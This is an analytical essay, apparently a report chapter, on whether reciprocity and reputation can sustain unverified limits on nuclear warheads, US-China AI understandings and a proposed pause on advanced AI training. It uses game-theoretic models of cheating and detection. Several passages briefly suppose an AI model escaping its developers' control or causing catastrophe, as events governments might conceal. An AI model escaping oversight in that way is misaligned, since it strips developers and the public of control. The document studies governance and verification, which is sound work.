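Independent estimates of Russia's deployed warheads fall on both sides of the old limit of 1,550. *Current status*, a page on a website that tracks Russian nuclear forces, put the total at about 1,530 in January 2026, on 575 deployed launchers. In March, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles, or 1,596 before counting any bombers. Yet they write that Russia "appears to remain below the limits". The estimates differ by more than the small excess that the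 State Department suspected in 2024, so they are too imprecise to show whether Russia is keeping its promise exactly.

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the same researchers, estimates that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026. This does not show that the United States had exceeded the limit either, because the researchers' estimates include weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

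Both countries could add warheads without building new missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia could in theory increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. It could arm its bombers within hours or days and load its submarines within months, but adding warheads to all its land-based missiles might take several years. The United States has 400 land-based Minuteman missiles, each carrying one warhead but designed to carry up to three. Some would need new parts to carry more, according to TWZ's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean*. The US Navy could also load more warheads onto its submarine missiles and reopen the four launch tubes on each submarine that it had sealed to comply with the treaty.

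American officials have kept this option open. Admiral Rich Correll, the commander of US nuclear forces, said in February that putting several warheads on each land-based missile would be the president's decision (TWZ, *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*). In March the air force tested a Minuteman with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere (Air Force Global Strike Command, *GT 255*, 2026). It had scheduled the test years before, so the launch is weak evidence of a change of policy. In July a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads, but complained that it was ready to do so quickly (Vesti).

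The voluntary limits also lack the treaty's definitions, so each government can now decide for itself which weapons count. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Aaron Stein say that the Oreshnik missiles in Belarus would violate New START, but that Putin treats the Oreshnik as an intercontinental missile only when it suits him.

### How long can reciprocity last without inspections?

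The earlier model assumed that a breach stays hidden for a fixed number of periods. Without inspections, it is more realistic to suppose that the other side has some chance, p, of discovering it each year. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 a year if both comply, 5 for a state that cheats undetected, and 1 once the other side responds. The expected value of cheating, V, is then

V = 5 + δ[(1 − p)V + p / (1 − δ)].

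Complying for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). It is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p).

With the inspections in the earlier example, p was 0.89, so a government with a discount factor of about 0.53 would comply. If ending inspections cut p to 0.1, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.91, so reciprocity could work only for governments that care a great deal about the future.

Larger breaches are also more likely to be discovered. Intelligence agencies may well notice if Russia adds 500 warheads, but not if it adds 20. Unverified reciprocity should therefore prevent large breaches better than small ones, which fits the State Department's finding about 2024. Small breaches matter less when each side has about 1,550 warheads, since 20 more would hardly change the balance.

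The restraint may end because one side fears cheating, before either side actually cheats. By December 2026 the last Russian declaration was more than four years old. As the figures go out of date, each government must guess more about the other's forces, and NTI warns that this encourages planning for the worst case. A country could then add warheads because it wrongly believes the other has broken the limits.

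So far the restraint appears to have lasted almost four years since Russia stopped sending data, including ten months without a treaty. But reciprocity may not be the reason. Both countries have trouble building new weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and America's Sentinel missile at least four. Both governments may also think they already have enough warheads. According to FAS, they planned their new forces assuming that neither country would exceed the limits.

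The launcher limit cannot show which explanation is right. When the two countries last exchanged totals, Russia had 540 deployed launchers and the United States 659, so both could have added some without reaching 700. The warhead limit is a better test because Russia was almost at the limit, but outsiders can't check it. Delays in building missiles do not explain restraint on warheads, at least on submarines, because both countries could load more warheads onto missiles they already have.

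Two changes would help to separate the explanations.

| Reason for restraint | If the other side added many warheads | If adding warheads became easier |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | It would soon add its own | It would still hold back |
| Lack of capacity | It would want to follow but could not do so quickly | It would add warheads whatever the other side did |
| No need for more | It would still hold back | It would still hold back |

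The clearest test of reciprocity would come if the United States openly reopened its submarine tubes and loaded more missiles because of China's growing arsenal. If Russia could add warheads but did not, something other than reciprocity must have been restraining it. If Russia followed within months, Lavrov's promise would look sincere, although Russia might have been planning an increase anyway. Stronger evidence would be that Russian officials had prepared extra warheads but delayed loading them while they watched American deployments.

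American restraint is harder to attribute to reciprocity. The administration denies having made any agreement, and it cites China as its main reason for wanting a different treaty. It may not have decided to add warheads yet. Because it has promised nothing, adding them would not be a breach and would do little harm to its reputation for compliance. Reciprocity may therefore be restraining only Russia.

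### The cuts of 1991

Washington and Moscow had limited nuclear weapons without a treaty once before. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons, although neither had a right to inspect the other's withdrawals.

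Gorbachev's quick answer suggests reciprocity, but both sides also had their own reasons to act. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and small nuclear weapons scattered among its republics endangered everyone. Bush announced his cuts before he knew whether Gorbachev would match them, so he evidently thought the United States could do without the weapons.

The restraint of 2026 is also more fragile than that of 1991 because a promise not to add warheads is easier to undo than cuts. A country that has destroyed its nuclear artillery shells has to make new ones, whereas Russia could load more warheads onto its submarines in months.

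The lack of verification still causes problems. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its share of the 1991 cuts. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate, with little confidence, that Russia has about 1,794 short-range warheads. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, explained why the United States wanted a different treaty, and said Russia's lead in these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

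Lewis proposes a pledge that would avoid some of this uncertainty. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers as long as the other two did. They could count one another's by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspections, only a list from each country of its weapons that fall under the limit. China has about 492 by Lewis's estimate, and would have about 642 if it loaded every launcher, so all three could accept the limit without cutting anything. But the pledge would not limit warheads, and it would test reciprocity only once one of the three wanted to go above 700.

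## The US-China understandings on AI and chips in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China made promises about AI that were even shorter than the missile pledge Lewis proposes, and mostly covered matters that satellites cannot observe. Over the same months they kept a truce on trade controls, with China holding back curbs on rare earths and the United States curbs on Chinese companies. Each side can usually detect a breach of the truce quickly and respond within days, which is not true of the AI promises.

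### One agreement in two versions

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China had its own reasons to take part. The American company Anthropic had recently given a limited release to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee, a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Beijing feared American firms would develop such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

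Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The two countries would also set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the same two commitments in nearly the same words as the seventh item on its list.

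The two versions differ mainly in what they call the technology. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to stay silent about an accident with an ordinary model could claim it was not an "SI incident". Trump seems to mean all AI by the term, but neither text makes this clear.

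Neither text defines an incident. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but neither government published that criterion as part of the deal. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

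### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Yonhap had understood the promised November exchange to mean this meeting. If Yonhap was right, the first exchange under the new dialogue was part of a conversation that also covered tariffs, farm goods and Iran.

Both of the new AI understandings reported from Shenzhen come from American officials speaking on television. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

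AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three descriptions Bessent gave of this second understanding. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Under the first wording, a person would have to take part in every strike that an AI system selects. Under the last, a general's order to start a campaign might be enough, even if software chose all the targets afterward.

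The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view and does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Neither Xi's words nor the omission contradicts what Bessent described. But if China ignored the military understanding, the United States would have no Chinese text to cite. The declaration that both leaders issued with Putin the same day does not provide one either. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes its contents as United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war.

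On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The leaders' next chance to explain it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

Two years earlier, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also brief, was not backed by a treaty and included no way to verify compliance, but both governments published it in matching words.

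| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use them | The same | What counts as control |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | On "SI" | On "AI" | What it should produce |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What an incident is and what each side must report |
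| Minimum guardrails, November 2026 | Trump, in an interview | Not in Xinhua's report | What the minimum is |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Only Xi's general call for human control of AI | "Major" and "involved" |

The limit in the 2024 statement is easy to recognise because it covers a single decision. A ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons is fairly close to what Schelling called "no gas", whereas a rule about "major" military actions is closer to "some gas".

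The 2024 promise was also easier to keep. Neither leader wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war, and the United States had already adopted a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" in 2022. By Guzman's reasoning, keeping such an easy promise shows little about a state's reliability. The temptation to break a promise is greater in conventional war, because a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. If China and the United States kept the wider promise despite that temptation, each would learn more about the other's reliability, provided it could tell whether the other had kept the promise.

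### What a breach would look like

All of these are political commitments by leaders, with a text of a few sentences or no text at all. None is a treaty, so the rules on material breach and suspension do not apply. The Iran nuclear deal was also a political commitment, but it ran to more than 150 pages and provided for inspections. Guzman's argument about legal form implies that a government risks very little of its reputation on a promise recorded only in a television interview. Trump tied the relationship to himself and Xi, telling Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while both were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That leaves open whether a successor would feel bound.

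A refusal to hold the dialogue would be the easiest breach to see and the least harmful. The guardrails have not been defined, so neither state can breach them yet.

A government could misuse the incident channel by keeping quiet about a serious accident. The United States and Russia can check each other's notices of missile launches because their satellites detect the launches. But an AI model that escapes its developers' control inside a Chinese or American laboratory may leave no trace that a foreign government could detect. The other side might learn of it months later from a leak, or never. If it did leak, the government that kept quiet could say that the event had not been an "incident".

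A breach of the military understanding would be even harder to prove. Satellites may show a drone taking off, but not whether an officer approved its target. A software change could also allow a drone that waits for approval in peacetime to attack without it. An officer might approve each strike in two seconds because the machine recommended it, and the two governments have not said whether that would count as human involvement.

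Under the model used for New START without inspections, if the yearly chance of discovery is 2 per cent, a government complies only if its discount factor is at least about 0.98, which few are likely to reach. The first good evidence of cheating might come from a war, when it would be too late for a matching breach to restore the agreement.

Both countries may still keep the promise. Commanders have their own reasons to stay in control of their weapons, just as governments had their own reasons not to use gas, so the two countries might comply even if reciprocity and reputation had no effect.

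### Rare earths for a suspended blacklist

The trade truce followed two rounds in which each side put pressure on the other. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, and two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. The two sides agreed a truce in May. Within weeks China complained about an American warning against using Chinese AI chips, while the United States accused China of delaying rare-earth licences and restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Each thought the other had broken the truce first. Talks in London in June restored it.

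The second round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. This "affiliates rule" brought thousands more Chinese companies under American controls. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which covered even some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff the next day. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to de-escalate. From 10 November the United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October controls, each for a year.

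Each government thus kept its strongest measure suspended but ready to use, as long as the other did the same. Each would notice if the other reinstated its measure, because export rules must be public for companies to obey them. It could then respond by ending its own suspension, which requires no new factory, weapon or allied consent. China took ten days to respond to the affiliates rule, whereas NATO took almost four years to respond to Russia over the CFE Treaty.

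In the repeated game, if the victim needs only two months to notice and respond, k is one-sixth of a year. The condition δ^k ≥ 0.5 then holds for any yearly discount factor above about 0.016, so even a government that cared almost nothing about next year would comply.

Quiet breaches are harder to deal with. The exchange left China's licensing rule of April 2025 in force, so officials could still slow shipments one application at a time. The White House claimed in November 2025 that new general licences would in effect remove Chinese controls going back to 2023, but China's commerce ministry announced only that it was suspending the October measures. Trade statistics show a fall in shipments within a month or two, but not whether policy, paperwork or weak demand caused it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House was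 still working with China to return shipments to what it called "appropriate levels".

According to Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, the truce also included a looser pledge by each side at Busan to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation, especially new controls on chips or rare earths. Triolo thought the main purpose of the May summit was to reaffirm this pledge, but that the leaders had apparently failed to do so. The Heritage Foundation (2026) noted in June that neither government had announced new export controls or tariffs at the summit, though the White House had again raised rare earths.

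The truce's original one-year term was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September the two leaders extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes this as extending the results of the trade talks held in Kuala Lumpur just before the Busan meeting. Those results included the exchange of suspensions. Repeated short renewals avoid the problem of a known last round as long as each side expects another renewal, but they also give each side a chance to make new demands at every deadline.

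### The chip rule of November

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. It took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Whether this broke the truce depends on which promise is meant. The rule controls where chips go and who may use them, so it did not by itself bring back the suspended blacklist of affiliates. But it was a new control on chips, and under the Busan pledge as Triolo describes it, the test is whether China regards it as a major escalation. Because that test depends on China's opinion, both governments can claim to be the injured party.

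China did not immediately respond to the rule by cancelling the summit or ending the truce. Xi met Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xinhua's report of the talks does not mention chips, and BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to maintain the truce. China could still respond separately, or quietly by slowing licences, which would take weeks to affect rare-earth shipments visibly. It may also be waiting to respond in Miami, where AsiaOne expects the leaders to discuss the future of the tariff truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the détente.

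If China does not retaliate against the rule, a believer in reciprocity could say the rule was too small to justify ending a valuable truce, while a sceptic could say China's threat was weaker than it looked. To avoid Brewster's complaint about theories that fit every outcome, an analyst would have to decide beforehand how large an American measure should bring back the October controls. Neither government has published such a threshold.

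In the longer run, the truce depends on each country needing what the other can withhold, and both are trying to reduce that need. Washington has approved sales to China of the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, but Bessent said in November that there had been few orders because China was building its own chip industry. Lee writes that Chinese AI firms want the computing power, but security officials in Beijing are wary of depending on it. Some Americans expect to replace Chinese rare earths quickly, which Triolo thinks is an illusion.

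In the model, if new mines and chip factories raised each side's payoff after cooperation ends from 1 to 2.5, the condition for keeping the truce would become δ^k ≥ 0.8. If the other side responded after two months, a yearly discount factor of about 0.26 would still be enough. But once a country can do as well without the truce as with it, even an immediate response will not deter a violation.

### Whether the talks build a record

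Supporters hope the talks will make the relationship less dependent on the two presidents. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that contacts between officials and between the two armed forces could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The September summit produced a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communication. Junmin Wang, a sociologist writing for DigiChina, argues more modestly that regular negotiation through the new boards on trade and investment may not create trust but could stop either side from wrecking the truce with a surprise move.

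George Chen, a Washington consultant quoted by Ng, suggests starting with easier subjects such as farm trade, which can produce results and build mutual trust. Downs and Jones would doubt that this trust extends to AI. China might buy all the soybeans it promised to buy and still conceal an AI accident, because promises to buy crops and promises to disclose accidents are hard to keep for different reasons. On their view, the two countries have almost no record with each other on AI and would have to build one through their dealings on AI itself.

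The incident channel could give each government better evidence of the other's reliability than the dialogue does. A government loses nothing by exchanging views, so its partner learns little from its attendance. If China warned the United States that a Chinese model had got out of control, or Washington disclosed a dangerous flaw in an American one, the government making the call would suffer embarrassment and might reveal secrets. A few such calls would therefore be evidence of reliability, and each would give the other side a reason to make the next one.

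Sceptics can point to how little either government has offered to give up. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the new trade and investment boards "a management device" because they leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that sees its lead as its protection has little reason to accept limits that would slow it. China also has conflicting aims, and Lee expects it to write rules for AI agents while racing to deploy them.

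Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. This would count heavily against a worldwide regulator, and it makes the binding treaties that some researchers propose look a long way off. But two states can reciprocate without a regulator. The chip truce has worked, so far as it has, because each government can see what the other does and retaliate. Kratsios's objection would matter more if Washington also refused the inspections or data exchanges needed to check whether the other side was keeping a promise about AI.

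## Whether reputation and reciprocity could hold an agreement limiting advanced AI

The United States and China have so far promised each other very little about AI. Some researchers propose agreements under which both would stop building more capable systems, and each would need to be confident that the other had stopped. A state that secretly broke such an agreement and built a far more capable AI might become too powerful to punish. Earlier treaties did not create this difficulty. The United States, for example, could still respond after discovering that Russia had built a forbidden missile.

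### Three proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

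The draft's main limit is on training, the process in which an AI model learns from data. Training is measured by the number of calculations it takes, called floating-point operations or FLOP. The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

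Members would have 120 days to move their AI chips into declared sites open to inspection. This would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would also use satellites, spies, interviews with researchers, and reports from whistleblowers, who could claim asylum. If they suspected a secret site, they could ask for a challenge inspection and get access within 24 hours.

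A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council could then order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. A member with credible evidence could take these actions alone as a last resort. A state that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. It would still face attack if it resumed dangerous work.

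Nearly all of these responses are forms of retaliation. They do not include letting the victim resume its own training, because Scher and colleagues think a second state racing to develop advanced AI would put everyone in more danger.

The draft's voting rule has a serious flaw. A challenge inspection needs a consensus of the Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The accuser would then have to rely on its own intelligence, sanctions and, in the end, attacks.

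Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building compliance checks into AI chips. Each chip would have a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case, which could prove what the chip had been used for without revealing other secrets. In one version, states use these processors only to show that they are complying. If one state cheats, the others reciprocate by no longer complying or providing proof.

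In another version, the chips block forbidden work, and states can change the rules only together. No government could then abandon the agreement overnight. But if one government unlocked its own chips, its rivals would need time to catch up because their chips would still be restricted. Aarne and Petrie think the version based on proof would probably be more stable, because the victim of a breach could respond at once.

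*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which rival powers hold back because each expects the others to sabotage any project that threatens them. This restraint relies on neither inspections nor promises. The paper compares MAIM to nuclear deterrence and presents it as a situation that may soon exist, rather than as a call to attack anyone.

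### A lead that ends the game

In the basic repeated game, a state that cheats profits until its partner notices and punishes it. With AI, the cheating state might first win a decisive lead, meaning an advantage so large that the other side can no longer punish it. It would then have no matching breach to fear. It could also worry less about its reputation, because other governments would have to deal with it anyway.

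Let p be the probability that secret cheating wins a decisive lead before anyone detects it, and V the value of that lead. G is the ordinary gain from cheating before discovery. L is the punishment, which the cheat suffers only if it fails to win the lead. Cheating pays if

G + pV > (1 − p)L.

In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a detection lag of four periods, G was 5.9. Ended cooperation cost the cheat 4.1, and lost business with other partners cost it 0.41C. If C is 10, L comes to 8.2 and the state complies. But if a decisive lead is worth 50, cheating pays once

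p > (L − G) / (V + L) = 2.3 / 58.2,

or about 4 per cent.

Nobody knows the true values of p and V, so these numbers are only illustrations. The table shows how the lowest p that makes cheating worthwhile changes with the detection lag and the prize.

| Detection lag (periods) | V = 20 | V = 50 | V = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 21% | 6% |
| 3 | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 | 8% | 4% | 1% |

Faster detection helps by raising the figures in the table and by lowering p, which falls because a secret project has less time to succeed.

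Making punishment harsher helps less. With V at 50 and a lag of four periods, a state with a 10 per cent chance of winning the lead will comply only if C rises from 10 to about 20. If its chance is 50 per cent, C must rise to about 140, because a state that expects to escape punishment half the time gives less weight to even a severe one.

Winning an AI race may bring less advantage than governments imagine. According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have challenged the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. But a government that wrongly expected such an advantage would still be tempted by it.

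### When winning is dangerous too

An unsafe AI could also destroy the state that built it. Suppose a rushed secret project has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would mean a loss of 200 for the cheating state. The expected value of winning is then 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200, or zero, and cheating is worthwhile only if p exceeds 28 per cent. If the loss would be 250, cheating is never worthwhile.

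Aarne and Petrie reach a similar result with a simple model. They give joint restraint a value of 1, and give both losing the race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Let U be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first state to cheat wins. Neither state gains by cheating if

U(1 − d)w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 0.74. A state would need odds of almost three to one before it cheated. If winning is worth 2, however, w has to stay below 0.56. When d is above 1 − 1/U, which is one-third for a prize of 1.5, no chance of winning is high enough to justify cheating. (The paper misprints this threshold as 1/U.)

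Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, which makes racing more attractive than their model implies. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states. That harm is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1. For equally matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win, the model's formulas give three outcomes.

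| Cost of catastrophe | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, even if the other pauses |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses, even if the other races |

In the middle range, both states want a joint pause, but each needs reassurance that the other will pause too. The more a state fears a catastrophe, the less reassurance it needs. Under the same formulas, a state that rates the harm from a catastrophe at 2 will pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the other will, while a state that rates it at 4 needs to be only 31 per cent sure. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is also possible, in which the leader pauses for safety while the other races to overtake it.

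Earlier models differed on which game AI rivals are playing. Roussel and colleagues trace the pessimistic view to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose model showed how competitors might skimp on safety to win. In that model, knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger, so transparency may not calm a race. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race threatens its participants so badly that the real problem is trust. A 2026 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows for both possibilities.

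The disagreement is largely about what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but none required a government to give up a lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent sees the American lead as a defence, which is evidence against Roussel and colleagues' view. A government may also fear its rival's AI but trust its own, and so still see winning as a prize.

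### How soon would anyone notice?

The detection lag depends on where the training takes place. Inspectors at a declared data centre can measure how much power it uses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training in a data centre whose operator claims to be running only finished models. Over a long training run, the test catches most violations within a day, whereas the United States took years to be sure about Russia's forbidden missile. But the result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and a cheat could look for another training method.

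Other verification tools are less ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. States could start using these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work. The other three use security features in chips, taps on the connections between chips, or sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around these three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most methods needed years of development, but noted that inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

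Secret sites are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. A facility with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but governments could not completely rule out a hidden one. Such a site might go undetected for months or years.

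Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. They also report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. The last column shows the effect of three more years of such progress, which would divide the time by 27.

| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach the limit | Time to train an equally capable model three years later |
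|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours |
| 100 | 117 days | 4 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days |

These times assume that every chip runs at full speed, so real runs would take longer. Even so, the draft's complaint procedure looks slow. It allows five days for an explanation and one for access to the site, and in that time a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the limit about five times.

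Reaching the limit would not by itself bring a decisive lead, since Scher and colleagues set it below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster about four months, which gives the other side more time to find it. But algorithmic progress would gradually use up that margin, and it can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of ordinary progress at once.

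This is why the draft restricts research as well as computing. But research is harder to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach. Existing AI models can also help with the research. Aarne and Petrie thought in April 2025 that AI already seemed to be speeding up algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues, writing later that year, doubted that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so their draft concentrates on training and leaves most uses of finished models unrestricted. Models have improved greatly since then. If they can now do much of the forbidden research, inspectors would also have to check what finished models are working on.

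The time to respond to cheating can shrink even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that both pause but keep adding chips. The follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The two sides therefore have to monitor each other more and more closely, and in Gan's main example the burden of monitoring outweighs the value of the pause to them after about 19 months.

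That would be far too short for Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan describes, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. But Gan chose the values in the example to illustrate the problem, not to predict how long a treaty would last. The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive, yet in its own figures a leader overtaken during a three-year pause would still reach the next major milestone first.

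### Would the victim restart the race?

If one state breaks a missile treaty, the other may regain some security by building its own missiles, but a state that responds to a broken AI agreement by resuming training also restarts a race that could endanger everyone, including itself.

In Gan's model, a country that discovers its rival is cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own programme and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is believable. These figures assume a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if one country races and 40 per cent if both do. If the chance with both racing were above about 53 per cent, the victim would do better by waiting. The AI race would then resemble the game of Chicken described for poison gas, in which a victim that retaliates makes its own position worse.

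A threat to restart a race becomes less believable as both governments come to see racing as more dangerous. That would not matter if the would-be cheat were equally afraid, because it would not want to race. The danger arises when a cautious government faces one that trusts its own engineers, because the confident government could cheat, believing that its rival would not dare to respond.

Under Aarne and Petrie's proof-based agreement, both sides would keep large numbers of chips that they could switch to forbidden training immediately. Being able to restart so quickly makes the threat to do so credible, but it could also turn one violation into a sudden and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could recover from a small breach if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a time, but the discovery of one secret data centre would leave everyone wondering whether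 there were others.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage would stop the cheating state's race, so its rivals would not need to start a second one. In the model above, sanctions increase the punishment L, while a believable threat of sabotage mainly reduces p, the chance that cheating succeeds. When the prize is large, reducing p is more effective. The example showed that a state with a 10 per cent chance of winning a lead worth 50 would cheat. If its rivals could cut that chance to 3 per cent, it would comply, even if the punishment stayed the same.

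Governments have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The targets were weaker or already hostile states. Between the United States and China, the threat of sabotage would deter only if each could see what the other was building and disrupt it.

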